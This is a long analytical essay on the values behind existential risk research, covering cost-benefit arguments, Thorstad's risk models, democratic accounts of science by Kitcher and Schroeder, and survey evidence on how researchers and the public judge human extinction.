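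Passing the test may not make a programme democratic. The extra pay that builders or miners demand for dangerous work shows how they value familiar risks to themselves, but they might still vote against spending $400 billion on reducing unfamiliar ones. Shulman and Thornley expect calls for such measures to win little public support while most people know little about the dangers. Their argument shows what people who care about their own survival should want if the risk estimates are right, but whether the public believes those estimates or wants the spending is a separate empirical question.

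The test also relies on value judgments. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, saving a life a century from now counts for about 1/870 as much as saving one today. Economists defend discounting partly by arguing that money invested now will grow, but a parent thinking about her grandchildren may find the result as strange as total utilitarianism.

### Whether moral traditions converge

Ord argues that people can reach a special concern about existential catastrophe from several moral starting points. He appeals to the harm to the living, the loss of the future, and also the past. Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century conservative, described society as a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn. On such a view, it would be especially bad to be the generation that broke a chain of about 10,000 others. Ord also treats virtues such as prudence and patience as ones that humanity as a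 whole can have or lack, so a civilisation that gambled with its survival would show a defect of character.

Cremer and Kemp deny that such reasons extend to the deep future, and they cite philosophers who care about extinction on other grounds. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns holds that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of people from being born. Others think humanity has value in itself, which is a reason to preserve it but not to make it as numerous as possible.

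These views lead to different priorities. Finneron-Burns' reasons support preventing a pandemic but offer little support for settling other planets. A person who values the chain of generations might pay for a refuge, since a few hundred survivors would continue it, but see no point in settling the galaxy. Ord is right that concern about extinction does not depend on utilitarianism, but Cremer and Kemp are right that this concern does not commit anyone to the rest of the field's agenda.

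Philosophers are still trying to establish how far non-utilitarian reasons extend. Giacomo Floris (2026) argues that respecting the rights of distant future people should be a key moral priority, even if their claims are weaker than those of people today. Rights seem better suited to protecting people who will exist, for example from a ruined climate, than to explaining what is wrong with an extinction that leaves nobody to hold them. Stefan Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, contends that caring as much about far-future people as about our contemporaries would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful, but he finds it plausible that we should do much more for the far future than we do now. Andreas Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, questions whether people have a duty to perform an action because it would have the best long-term results. Floris and Riedener both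 support more concern for the future than governments currently show, but neither conclusion requires putting the far future first.

### Which priorities survive on present lives alone

Counting only people now alive leaves out some of what most people value. *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter*, a forum post, points out that a government planning flood defences for 2042 would underinvest if it ignored residents not yet born. But including near descendants changes Shulman and Thornley's result very little, since four fifths of the benefit already goes to the living. The result changes more when people care about what happens after the next few generations.

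| Priority | Case on present lives alone | What concern for the far future changes |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing pandemics | Strong, even for one no worse than COVID-19 | More weight on pathogens that could kill everyone |
| Preventing nuclear war | Strong if Ord's 5% per century is about right | Lower rank, because Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at only 0.1% |
| AI safety research | Good if the risk is substantial and the research works | A case for much larger budgets, even at a very small risk |
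| Long-term refuges | Weak, since they would save few of the living | Strong, since survivors could rebuild |
| Avoiding permanent technological stagnation | Limited to the cures and comforts that living people would miss | A catastrophe for those who prize a technologically advanced future |
| Settling space | Weak, since it would protect few living people | Strong for those who value the extra lives |

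The measures in the first three rows pass a government's cost-benefit test on Shulman and Thornley's assumptions, but they may not be the best way to save lives. Alexander calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse is worth 7,000 present lives, which good health charities could save for about $30 million. He doubted that this would cause conflict in practice, because $30 million spent on existential risk should reduce it by much more than one in a million. By Shulman and Thornley's figures, however, their programme costs $400 million for each one-in-a-million reduction, or $80 million on their preferred estimate, so a donor who counted all living people equally would choose the charities over the programme as a whole. The AI measures could still beat the charities if $10 billion lowered the risk by more than about 0.03 percentage points, which is roughly 3 per cent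 of Ord's estimate of the risk from AI over a decade.

Eli Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, tested Alexander's claim and reached a similar conclusion, that ranking existential risks above both near-term causes and lesser global catastrophes may require concern for future people. One reader of Lifland's post added that the first billion dollars was probably very cost-effective, but that later spending might achieve 10 to 100 times less per dollar. A donor concerned only with the near term could then reasonably prefer to prevent malaria. These diminishing returns matter more now that spending has grown. Shulman and Thornley put yearly spending on catastrophic AI risk at under $100 million, and Coefficient Giving's grants for AI safety alone are now several times that.

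Concern for present lives could even favour a different policy on AI. The philosopher William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, replied to Alexander that agreement between people who care about the near term and people who care about the long term would be "a very fragile state of affairs". People who learned how powerful AI could be, but cared only about their own generation, might want to build it faster for the sake of longer and happier lives. On Shulman and Thornley's population figures, about 6 per cent of Americans alive today will die of ordinary causes in the next decade. If advanced AI would save all of them (an extreme assumption), a ten-year delay would benefit the living only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 6 percentage points. A strong longtermist would accept the delay for a far smaller reduction.

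### How high risk estimates affect the long-future case

The case from present lives turns much of the dispute about values into one about probabilities. Karnofsky, for example, writes in *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good as “deaths prevented”* that he is convinced of the importance of extinction-level risks mostly because he thinks they are very large and very neglected. He is less sure that people should work on very small extinction risks, and has mixed feelings about whether giving someone a good life is as valuable as preventing a premature death.

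If only present lives count, a higher risk of extinction makes prevention more valuable. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that a higher risk tends to make prevention less valuable when the reasoning depends on the long future. His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century of human life the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The probability that humanity survives this century is 1 − *r*, the probability that it also survives the next is (1 − *r*)², and so on. Summed over all centuries, the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. The future is therefore worth four centuries of human life if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and 999 centuries if it is 0.1 per cent.

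Suppose every century has the same value *v* and carries the same risk *r*. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by *fr*. Surviving is worth *v*/*r*, the value of this century plus everything expected afterwards, so the reduction is worth *fv* and the risk cancels out. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the risk is 20 per cent or 2 per cent. If future centuries become steadily more valuable, a high risk lowers the value of prevention, because a humanity that escapes one danger will probably soon succumb to another. In Thorstad's model of linear growth, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth half a century at today's value if the risk is 20 per cent, but 50 centuries if it is 0.2 per cent.

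People who believe that the risk is high and that prevention has astronomical value can avoid this result if the danger is temporary, an idea Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent per century for two centuries and 0.01 per cent afterwards. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same reduction is worth only three, because humanity has about a 1 per cent chance of surviving that long.

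Thorstad finds the usual reasons to expect such a drop inconclusive. Humanity may become wiser, but nobody has explained how wisdom would lower the risk so much so soon. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but they will also have more powerful technology. Colonies on other planets would protect people from asteroids, which Ord considers a small part of the danger, but would do less against engineered pathogens or hostile AI. In a later paper, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), Thorstad adds that correcting three common errors puts the value of prevention well below leading estimates.

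He does not address the argument that advanced AI might end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage the risks. This omission matters a lot to the dispute about priorities. Alexander reported a sense among longtermists that within a century a technological transformation will either end civilisation or solve its problems. That belief is a version of the time of perils hypothesis.

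Thorstad acknowledges that his argument does little to challenge measures that are justified by the present lives they would save. But it does affect how much disagreement about future people matters. If the risk stays at 20 per cent per century, surviving this century is worth five centuries of human life, so someone who counts everyone has about five times as much reason to prevent extinction as someone who counts only this century's people. If the risk falls to 0.01 per cent after two centuries, that figure rises to about 8,000 times.

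## The case that a research field need not share the public's values

Some defenders accept that researchers and the public may value the future very differently, but don't think this is a fault in the research. They argue that nobody checks whether number theorists or beetle specialists share the public's values, and that existential risk researchers should likewise be judged on their evidence and arguments.

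### Majorities have been wrong

A few centuries ago, most Europeans accepted slavery and the legal subordination of women, and few worried about animal suffering. Benjamin Lay, a Quaker in colonial Pennsylvania, campaigned against slavery when most of his neighbours tolerated it. Jeremy Bentham argued that animal suffering matters, and John Stuart Mill argued for the equality of women. If they had needed to share their contemporaries' values before seeking change, they could not have started. People who give great weight to future generations may be in the same position.

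The obvious weakness of this argument is that people remember the minorities who turned out to be right. Many other small groups held moral views that nobody now defends, so the abolitionists' success does not show that an unpopular view is likely to be correct. It does show that popularity is poor evidence on moral questions. Cremer and Kemp can accept this, because they ask only that experts have strong arguments when they dismiss the public's moral intuitions.

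Lay, Bentham and Mill also worked by persuasion. Their example supports a researcher's freedom to argue for unpopular values, but not to act on them in ways that put other people at risk.

### Future people cannot answer surveys

If Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future people have a stake in humanity's survival, the 8 billion now alive are fewer than one in a million of those with a stake. Even a perfect poll of everyone alive would leave out almost all of this larger group, and would probably favour the interests of the living. A field full of longtermists might therefore correct an imbalance in ordinary politics, where future people have no vote.

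Whether future people have a stake depends on which people one means. Someone who will be born in 2150 whatever we do has an interest in the climate she will live in, and people who would live under a permanent dictatorship have an interest in preventing it. But on person-affecting views, extinction does not harm the people it prevents from existing. A longtermist who appeals to the votes these people cannot cast has therefore already assumed one of the values in dispute.

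The authority of researchers who speak for future people is also a problem, because future people can neither instruct nor dismiss them. Some defenders compare longtermists' influence to the military governments that the Union installed in the South after the American Civil War, which overrode local white majorities to protect the rights of Black Americans. But unlike future people, Black Americans could say what they wanted, and Black men were soon voting.

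### Specialisation and moral uncertainty

Defenders also argue that a research system gains when people with unusual values work on the questions they care about. Suppose a country has 1,000 research posts, 990 in medicine and 10 in existential risk, and 1 per cent of its people are strong longtermists. If every field had to match the public's mix of values, longtermists would hold about ten posts in medicine and, on average, a tenth of a post in existential risk. If people chose their own fields, longtermists might fill all ten posts in existential risk and none in medicine. They would still hold about ten posts in total, and both groups might prefer this arrangement.

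Both groups benefit only while the other 99 per cent do not much mind what the specialists do. Medical researchers may be happy to let ten philosophers write about universal surveillance, but they would object to wearing a surveillance device such as a freedom tag. Dividing fields by their values can also leave too little variety within each field. If everyone who studies extinction shares a moral outlook, they may all miss dangers that matter more under a different one.

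Defenders also respond to Cremer and Kemp's worry about moral uncertainty. They argue that copying public opinion is an odd way to hedge against it, because the public may give almost no weight to something that matters enormously, as most people once did with animal suffering. They add that a society can hedge through its whole budget. Governments and charities spend most of their money on people now alive, so a small field devoted to the far future makes overall spending more varied, even if the field's own members all agree.

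But Cremer and Kemp want studies of public intuitions, and public deliberation, to constrain theory, because every moral theory has some implications that seem wrong. They do not propose to copy opinion polls. The portfolio argument is also better suited to grants than to policies, because a grant for research on the far future leaves the malaria budget in place, whereas a country either has universal surveillance or does not.

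Defenders have a stronger argument when they say that a moral view's influence should depend partly on how likely it is to be right. Few people would want a field to include racists in proportion to their numbers in the population. Anyone who wants research to reflect public values therefore has to explain which values should count and at what stage of the research.

### Kitcher's well-ordered science

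The philosopher Philip Kitcher developed a theory of how research agendas should answer to the public. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, explains that Kitcher begins by denying that science can simply aim at truth. There are endless truths that nobody needs to know, so scientists have to pick out the significant ones, which depend on people's interests and circumstances. Kitcher imagines a procedure for taking account of those interests, rather than a formula for adding them up, and *Science's Social Responsibility*, in Issues in Science and Technology, outlines it.

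1. Citizens with different preferences learn what each line of research might achieve. They discuss it and revise their preferences out of respect for one another's.
2. Once they have agreed which problems matter and how much, impartial experts estimate the chances that research will deliver what they want.
3. A disinterested arbitrator draws up possible agendas.
4. The citizens vote for the agenda that best reflects the wishes of the community.

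Science is "well-ordered" if its agenda matches the one this procedure would produce, even if no one carries it out. Kitcher rejects setting the research agenda by ordinary majority vote, which he calls "vulgar democracy" and thinks could lead to a tyranny of the ignorant. According to a review in American Scientist, he also rejects the present system, in which scientists decide together with the "paymasters" who fund them. Existential risk research, with its few large donors, clearly fits that system.

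A poll cannot show that the field fails Kitcher's test, because respondents have not gone through the deliberation the test requires. Bostrom guesses that most people would favour reducing existential risk after reasonable deliberation, which is close to predicting that at least part of the field's agenda would pass. The result might also depend on who takes part. Kitcher's 2001 version concerns the citizens of a single society, while the ethical theory behind his 2011 version involves deliberation among all of humanity. The wider group seems more suitable for a danger that threatens everyone, but its verdict is even harder to predict.

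Existential risk also makes the second step difficult. Kitcher is concerned by the claim that only 10 per cent of health research money goes to the diseases that cause 90 per cent of the world's disease burden. In *Biomedical research, neglected diseases, and well-ordered science*, Reiss and Kitcher (2009) favour a "fair-share principle", by which each disease receives resources in proportion to the suffering it causes. Researchers can estimate that suffering from records, but there are no such records for AI because it has never caused a global catastrophe. If Ord's 10 per cent per century is the chance that AI will kill 5 billion people, the expected toll is 5 million deaths a year. If the chance is a thousand times smaller, the expected toll is 5,000 a year. Citizens would need impartial experts to tell them which figure to use, but many of the people who produce such estimates work in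 the field under review.

Keren rejects Kitcher's ideal for more general reasons. A society can value democracy without wanting to make every choice democratically. Real voting may have benefits that an imaginary vote lacks, such as its effect on citizens' character. People also have a right to spend their own time and property on research that a majority would reject. Keren would still treat it as a warning sign if, in the imagined deliberation, well-informed citizens would reject an agenda. Its supporters should then ask whether they have overlooked somebody's interests or given too much weight to their own. Existential risk researchers could accept this demand and keep their right to disagree.

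### Schroeder's democratic values

In *Democratic Values* (2021), the philosopher S. Andrew Schroeder examines the values inside a study rather than the choice of topic. He discusses the Global Burden of Disease Study, which reported in 1996 that psychiatric conditions caused 10.5 per cent of the world's disease burden. Its researchers had given less weight to future health losses than to present ones, and more weight to losses in middle life than to those of infants or the elderly. Without these weightings, the share drops to 5.6 per cent. Both figures are correct given the values behind them, but a reader who sees only the headline figure cannot tell how much it depends on those values.

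Schroeder proposes that scientists base their main results on the public's values and report what follows from other values, including their own, as a clearly labelled alternative. Surveys or deliberation would establish what the public values. Scientists would then remove values that are illegitimate in a democracy, such as racist ones, and correct those that rest on false beliefs. Citizens who disagree with the outcome would still have reason to accept the results for public purposes, because their values were taken into account, just as their votes are in an election they lose. Schroeder recognises that this reason is weaker in private life. A woman who is unusually cautious about her health might accept that the government should permit a pesticide but still refuse to use it in her own garden.

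Existential risk researchers often make similar choices. To rank possible disasters, they have to decide whether to discount future lives, how much worse it is for everyone to die than for nine in ten people to die, and whether permanent stagnation is a catastrophe. Under Schroeder's proposal, a report would lead with the ranking that follows from the public's values and give the strong longtermist ranking as an alternative. Researchers could keep their topics, since he says they should generally be free to choose projects the public would not. In his view, though, the public need not pay for them. He leaves open whose values should count when research concerns several countries, as research on existential risk nearly always does.

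The proposal could oblige scientists to base their work on a majority's moral mistakes. In *The Limits of Democratizing Science* (2022), Schroeder allows them to overrule the public only when its values conflict with the equality of citizens, on which democratic authority rests. This exception covers racist and sexist values, but not every harmful one. A scientist following his rule could side with Lay or Mill against a majority, but not with Bentham on animals. Schroeder rejects a broader rule that would let scientists correct any grave moral error, because they would disagree about which errors are grave and their own values would again influence the results. Mapping Ignorance's *Too much democracy in democratic science?* (2023) questions even the exception for racist and sexist values, arguing that scientists have often been worse than the public at recognising values that conflict with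 democracy.

It is unclear whether researchers may overrule a public that is indifferent to future people. If democracy requires us to treat future people as equals, ignoring them is like ignoring women or a racial minority, and researchers may overrule the public. If it requires equality only among fellow citizens, ignoring future people is more like ignoring animals. Schroeder's reasoning seems to fit the second reading better, because he bases the exception on the equal standing of the citizens whose votes give a majority its authority. On that reading, researchers would have to persuade the public to care about the far future before building that concern into their main results.

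### Whether researchers are an elite

Landemore defines an elite as a group that is both unrepresentative and powerful. Almost every research field is unrepresentative, since a random selection of the public would hardly ever resemble a physics department. The complaint against existential risk researchers therefore depends on whether they have power.

Cremer and Kemp expect the reply that existential risk researchers are scholars, not decision-makers. They answer that these scholars are quickly and deliberately gaining influence. A report by the UN Secretary-General has mentioned existential risks, and Boris Johnson, then British prime minister, referred to Ord. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, passes researchers' advice to the UK government.

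These examples are good evidence of access, but not of the power to decide. A prime minister who cites a philosopher can still ignore his advice, and legislation usually has to get past officials, politicians and interest groups with other values. Landemore's definition fits the field's large donors better, because they decide which projects to fund.

Advisers can still have considerable influence when a subject has few experts. Cremer and Kemp observe that *The precipice* recommends research on safe AI rather than delaying or stopping AI development, even though Ord acknowledges that delay could reduce the risk. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience echoed his recommendations in *Future Proof*, a report for UK policymakers. If ministers hear from nobody else, they may never consider delay.

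### From private inquiry to imposed risk

How far researchers may follow their own values depends on what they are doing. Suppose a researcher regards permanent technological stagnation as an existential catastrophe, and so wants more safety research rather than a delay in building advanced AI. Her work could pass through four stages.

| Stage | What she does | Who bears the consequences |
|---|---|---|
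| Private inquiry | Uses a donor's money to study how people could keep control of advanced AI | Mainly herself and the donor |
| Publicly funded research | Asks a national science agency to pay for the same project | Taxpayers, and researchers whose projects lose out |
| Policy advice | Tells ministers to fund safety research and not to delay AI | Everyone the policy affects |
| Action that imposes risk | Helps a company to build and release a system that could kill many people | Everyone the system could harm |

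She is freest in private inquiry. Keren's point about time and property applies here, and Schroeder would also let her choose the topic. The philosopher Heather Douglas gives another reason not to interfere. Douglas denies that science is free of values or of responsibility to society, but argues that inquiry has its own norms, which must be protected if it is to produce knowledge. But such inquiry is rarely entirely private. Many governments give tax relief on charitable donations, so taxpayers may cover part of the cost. And if her work made AI systems more powerful as well as easier to control, she might already be imposing a risk on others.

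A researcher who applies for public money cannot rely on freedom of inquiry, because the right to study something does not oblige others to pay for it. She can still try to persuade the public that majorities make moral mistakes, or that a varied research system finds things a uniform one would miss. She might do better with Shulman and Thornley's argument that work on existential risk could save people now alive. The funding decision can be legitimate even if citizens do not vote on her project. As Keren argues, a community could decide democratically to run its research institutions on some other principle, such as leaving the choice to a panel of scientists.

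The case for specialisation fails when a researcher advises ministers, because people who do not share her values have to live with the results. Suppose delaying advanced AI by ten years would lower the risk of extinction by 7 percentage points but would have a 10 per cent chance of becoming a permanent ban. If she thinks permanent stagnation is as bad as extinction, the delay does more harm than good. Someone who would be content with a world without advanced AI would count only the 7-point reduction in risk. The two can disagree about the delay while accepting the same forecasts, so ministers who hear only "do not delay" are adopting her view of stagnation without knowing it.

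Schroeder's rule would require the researcher to begin with what follows from the public's values and then give her own analysis separately, where she could explain what future people stand to lose. Schroeder (2016) acknowledges in *Using Democratic Values in Science* that the rule can in effect oblige scientists to advocate policies they reject. The researcher could avoid this by declining to act as an adviser and instead campaigning in her own name, as Lay and Mill did.

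Once a researcher helps to release a dangerous system, the fact that majorities have often been wrong is not enough to justify setting aside the public's values. A surgeon may be right that an operation would save a patient's life, but she still needs the patient's consent. Society also can't hedge by letting different groups follow different values, because one release exposes everybody. Zeynep Pamuk, a political theorist at Oxford, argues in Undark's *Risky Science and Public Consent* (2024) that scientists now mostly decide for themselves whether risky research goes ahead, and that the decision should be much more inclusive and open. She also suggests restricting research into dangerous new technologies, according to King's College London's description of her book *Politics and Expertise*.

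The interests of future people still count at this stage, but they do not give the researcher authority to act. Future people have a stake in avoiding extinction and perhaps in having the technology, and nobody can ask them how they would weigh the two. Nor can every living person be expected to consent. Delay would also harm people if AI would have cured some of those who die waiting, so a rule requiring everyone's agreement would forbid both building AI and delaying it. The realistic alternative is a collective decision in which people who expect to benefit from AI and people who fear it each have a say. The duty to seek such a decision falls mainly on the companies and governments that build or permit AI, and on researchers to the extent that they work for them.

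## How bad researchers and the public think human extinction would be

Most claims about what existential risk researchers value are based on the field's best-known texts. Surveys have mostly covered people close to the field rather than the researchers themselves: effective altruists, AI alignment researchers (who work on getting AI systems to do what people intend), and people who call existential risk their most important cause. A 2019 experiment asked people in that last group and members of the public the same question about extinction.

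### Surveys of people close to the field

Effective altruists are the easiest of these groups to reach. About 2,000 of them volunteered their views in 2024. Their median age was 31. Sixty-nine per cent were men, 75 per cent were white and 70 per cent placed themselves on the political left. They were divided over whether effects on the very long-term future matter most in doing good, and their average answer was close to neutral. They would have given about 35 per cent of the movement's resources to longtermist causes, slightly less than to helping people in the near term. Nobody can check how well these volunteers represent the movement, because its true make-up is unknown.

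AE Studio, an organisation with an alignment research programme, surveyed about 250 effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers in 2024. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on two online forums, and offered to donate $40 for each eligible response. Only about a quarter of the effective altruists agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, although they expected the movement as a whole to be much more supportive. They also rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk or existential risk in general, and expected other members to say the opposite. Effective altruists therefore seem to overestimate how longtermist their movement is. But AE Studio excluded people who do technical alignment work from the effective altruist sample, which probably made it less longtermist.

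The alignment researchers were mostly under 30, and 84 per cent were men. About 55 per cent called themselves progressive, and only four people chose conservative. On a questionnaire about moral attitudes, they scored low on respect for tradition and high on compassion. Their compassion scores were lower than those of the effective altruists, and they put more weight on individual liberty. AE Studio compared these scores between its two groups, which shows little about how either group differs from the public. It also reported that more than 70 per cent of all respondents discounted the future very little. However, it measured this by asking about smaller sums of money now and larger sums later, and someone who is patient about money may still be indifferent to people born in a thousand years.

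Neither effective altruists nor alignment researchers are a good substitute for existential risk researchers. Most effective altruists do other work for a living, and alignment researchers study only one of the dangers. Some alignment researchers may have chosen the work because they fear for their own lives or like the technical problems. In February 2026, shortly before a meeting, 59 leaders in existential risk and AI safety answered questions about probabilities, dates and budgets, so their answers mix beliefs with values. Anita, a master's student at University College London, has invited people who work on extreme risks to answer a survey about their general beliefs, careers and backgrounds. Her survey is more relevant to the dispute, though students and volunteers can also take part.

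### Parfit's three outcomes

The 2019 experiment uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Almost anyone would rank peace as best and the total war as worst. Parfit asked which difference is greater, the one between peace and 99 per cent dead or the one between 99 and 100 per cent dead. He thought the second was, because survivors of the smaller war could rebuild and civilisation might last for millions of years. He expected most people to disagree.

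Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested his prediction with three slightly different outcomes:

- There is no catastrophe.
- A catastrophe immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population.
- A catastrophe immediately kills 100 per cent of the world's population.

"The Psychology of Existential Risk" adapts Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. It replaces "peace" with "no catastrophe", because "peace" has pleasant associations of its own, and omits the kind of catastrophe as an unnecessary detail. It also lowers 99 per cent to 80 per cent to make recovery more believable. Respondents first ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe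 and the 80 per cent catastrophe or the one between that catastrophe and extinction. Those who chose the second difference are counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

The change from 99 to 80 per cent also makes that answer easier to give. With 8 billion people alive, the first difference is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion. The second is greater only for someone who thinks losing humanity's future is worse than another 4.8 billion deaths. With Parfit's 99 per cent, the threshold would be 7.84 billion deaths.

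The table shows four possible respondents, with badness measured in deaths. It is based on the assumption that humanity also loses its whole future if the survivors fail to recover.

| What the respondent thinks | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|
| Only the deaths matter | 6.4 billion | 1.6 billion |
| Losing the future is as bad as 4 billion deaths, and survivors would certainly recover | 6.4 billion | 5.6 billion |
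| Losing the future is as bad as 10 billion deaths, and survivors would certainly recover | 6.4 billion | 11.6 billion |
| Losing the future is as bad as 10 billion deaths, but survivors have only an even chance of recovering | 11.4 billion | 6.6 billion |

The question is therefore a rough measure of values. The second respondent cares a great deal about the future but gives the same answer as the first, who does not care about it at all. The third counts as finding extinction uniquely bad, although her figure of 10 billion lives is a millionth of Bostrom's 10¹⁶. The fourth has the same values as the third but gives the opposite answer because she is more pessimistic about recovery. Even a strong longtermist would choose the first difference if she thought the survivors would probably never rebuild.

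The answer does affect a real choice, though. Stopping a disaster that would not have killed everyone would prevent something like the first difference, while a refuge that kept some people alive through an otherwise total disaster would prevent something like the second.

### What members of the public answered

Schubert and colleagues first asked 183 Americans some simpler questions, and 78 per cent said that human extinction would be bad. On seven-point scales, respondents felt strongly that it needs to be prevented (an average of 6.0) and that they had a moral obligation to prevent it (5.7). They also leaned towards funding prevention ahead of areas such as education and health care (5.4). So indifference to extinction does not explain the public's answers to Parfit's question.

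The main study had 1,251 British participants, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each read one of five randomly assigned versions of the three outcomes. The control version was the plain one above. A "salience" version added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, explaining that humanity could still have a long future if some people survived but none if everybody died.

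The "utopia" version said that unless humanity went extinct, it would live for a very long time in a world better than today's in every conceivable way, without war, crime or depression. In the 80 per cent catastrophe, humanity would first recover to its original size. The other two versions were about zebras and sterilisation.

A second study repeated all five versions with 855 Americans, and a third used the control and utopia versions with 196 Oxford students. Finally, 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause read one of the same two versions. The table shows what share of each group found extinction uniquely bad, counting only people who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

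| Version | UK sample | US sample | Oxford students | Existential risk as top cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23.5% (50 of 213) | 18.8% (27 of 144) | 36.9% (24 of 65) | 85.7% (24 of 28) |
| Zebras | 44.3% (98 of 221) | 34.6% (55 of 159) | not asked | not asked |
| Sterilisation | 46.6% (97 of 208) | 28.8% (44 of 153) | not asked | not asked |
| Salience | 50.3% (97 of 193) | 39.5% (58 of 147) | not asked | not asked |
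| Utopia | 76.7% (165 of 215) | 66.9% (105 of 157) | 76.8% (63 of 82) | 94.6% (35 of 37) |

Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He predicted that most people would think the difference between the first two outcomes was greater than the difference between the last two. When asked without further prompting, about four in five members of the public did think so, while six in seven of those who put existential risk first thought the second difference was greater.

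The percentages leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes in some other order, including 17 per cent of the British control group and a third of the students who read the control version. Some of them may have misread the question, and others may think it worse for a fifth of humanity to survive than for nobody to. In either case, they did not say that extinction was uniquely bad. Counting them in the total lowers the control figures to 19 per cent in Britain, 16 per cent in the United States and 77 per cent in the existential risk group, so the gap between the public and that group hardly changes.

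### Zebras and sterilisation

Schubert and colleagues suspected that people choose the first difference because they feel for the victims, and the deaths of 80 per cent of humanity are so terrible that the deaths of the remaining 20 per cent seem to add little. If so, more people should find extinction uniquely bad when they feel less for the victims, or when nobody dies.

To test the first possibility, the researchers replaced humanity with the world's zebras, whose extinction would have little effect on people. The share who found extinction uniquely bad nearly doubled in both countries. This fits the first possibility, but people may also apply a different standard to animals. Those who care about wildlife usually talk about saving species, and rarely about the life of each zebra. People may think the survival of the species matters most for animals, but hold on reflection that humans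 matter mainly as individuals. In that case, the zebra result would reflect their values and would not mean that sympathy had distracted them.

The sterilisation version is a better test because it is still about humans. The catastrophe leaves 80 or 100 per cent of people unable to have children but kills no one. In Britain, the share who found extinction uniquely bad doubled from 23 to 47 per cent. In the United States, it rose only from 19 to 29 per cent, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Deaths evidently explain part of how the public judges extinction, at least in Britain.

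But even with no deaths to consider, 53 per cent of the British respondents and 71 per cent of the Americans still judged that four fifths of humanity becoming infertile was a bigger step than the last fifth following and the species ending. Perhaps they thought of the grief of billions of people who wanted children. If so, they were again focusing on harm to people alive now, though the harm was grief rather than death.

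### The people who put existential risk first

For the last study, Schubert and colleagues recruited participants through the Effective Altruism Newsletter and social media groups devoted to reducing existential risk. Of the 196 people who responded, they kept the 83 who named existential risk as their most important cause, then dropped 12 who failed an attention check. The remaining 71 had an average age of 30.5, and 14 per cent were women.

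Only 28 of them answered the control version of the crucial question, so the true share in the population they came from could plausibly be anywhere from about 69 to 94 per cent. Chance alone cannot explain the gap between this group and the British control group, whose corresponding range is about 18 to 30 per cent.

The way Schubert and colleagues chose the group is a more serious problem. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than any other disaster has an obvious reason to make existential risk her top cause, and someone who doesn't is more likely to choose another. Selecting people by their top cause therefore largely selects them by their answer. This does no harm to the main use Schubert and colleagues made of the result, which was to check that their question measures something connected with real behaviour. But it matters a great deal if one treats the 28 as a sample of existential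 risk researchers. They did not have to be researchers, and a scientist who studies pandemics because millions could die, but who doesn't read effective altruist newsletters, had little chance of being included. Kuhlemann works in the field but does not think extinction is vastly more important than lesser disasters, and would presumably have answered as most of the public did.

Familiarity may also have raised the figure. Parfit's passage is famous among people who worry about extinction, and many of the 28 had probably seen the puzzle and his answer before. They would then have been giving a settled opinion, whereas most of the public were answering for the first time.

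Age and education explain at most some of the gap. The Oxford students were younger than the existential risk group and studied at one of the field's main centres. In the control version, 37 per cent of them found extinction uniquely bad, more than in either public sample but 49 percentage points below the existential risk group.

The experiment is good evidence that, when asked the plain question, people committed to reducing existential risk judge extinction differently from most of the public. It is weaker evidence about existential risk researchers. If the field is as varied as Beard and Torres describe, the figure for all researchers is probably below 86 per cent, though no one has measured it.

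### Different values or different attention

The gap between researchers and the public in the control version could reflect different values. The public may have understood that extinction ends humanity's future and decided that this matters less than billions of deaths. Or they may not have thought about the future, in which case a little reflection would narrow the gap.

Schubert and colleagues favour the second reading, at least in part. In the salience version, the share who found extinction uniquely bad doubled in both countries, though people were given no new scientific information and were only reminded that humanity has a future if some people survive. In a blog post also titled *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert (2019) concludes that the public's views on the question may be relatively unstable, because the question is hard and most people have thought little about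 it.

People who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems whose intuitive answers are wrong, were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This is weak evidence that careful thinking leads people to that view, because the association was modest and people who do well on the test may also differ from others in education or values.

After reading the reminder, half the British respondents and 60 per cent of the Americans still disagreed with Parfit and chose the first difference. Clear majorities agreed with him only in the utopia version, which adds a promise about how good the future will be. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, therefore overstated the result when it reported that most people don't share Parfit's view until they have to go beyond their gut feeling and reflect on what extinction means in the long term.

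The reminder also draws attention only to the long-term consequences, with those words in bold type, so some respondents may have guessed which answer the experimenters wanted. No version reminded people what 6.4 billion deaths would involve. If the answers depend on what people are thinking about, such a reminder might have moved some of the existential risk group towards the public's view. It would then be unclear which group was overlooking something. People who spend years reading about the far future could neglect the immediate harm, just as the public neglects the long term.

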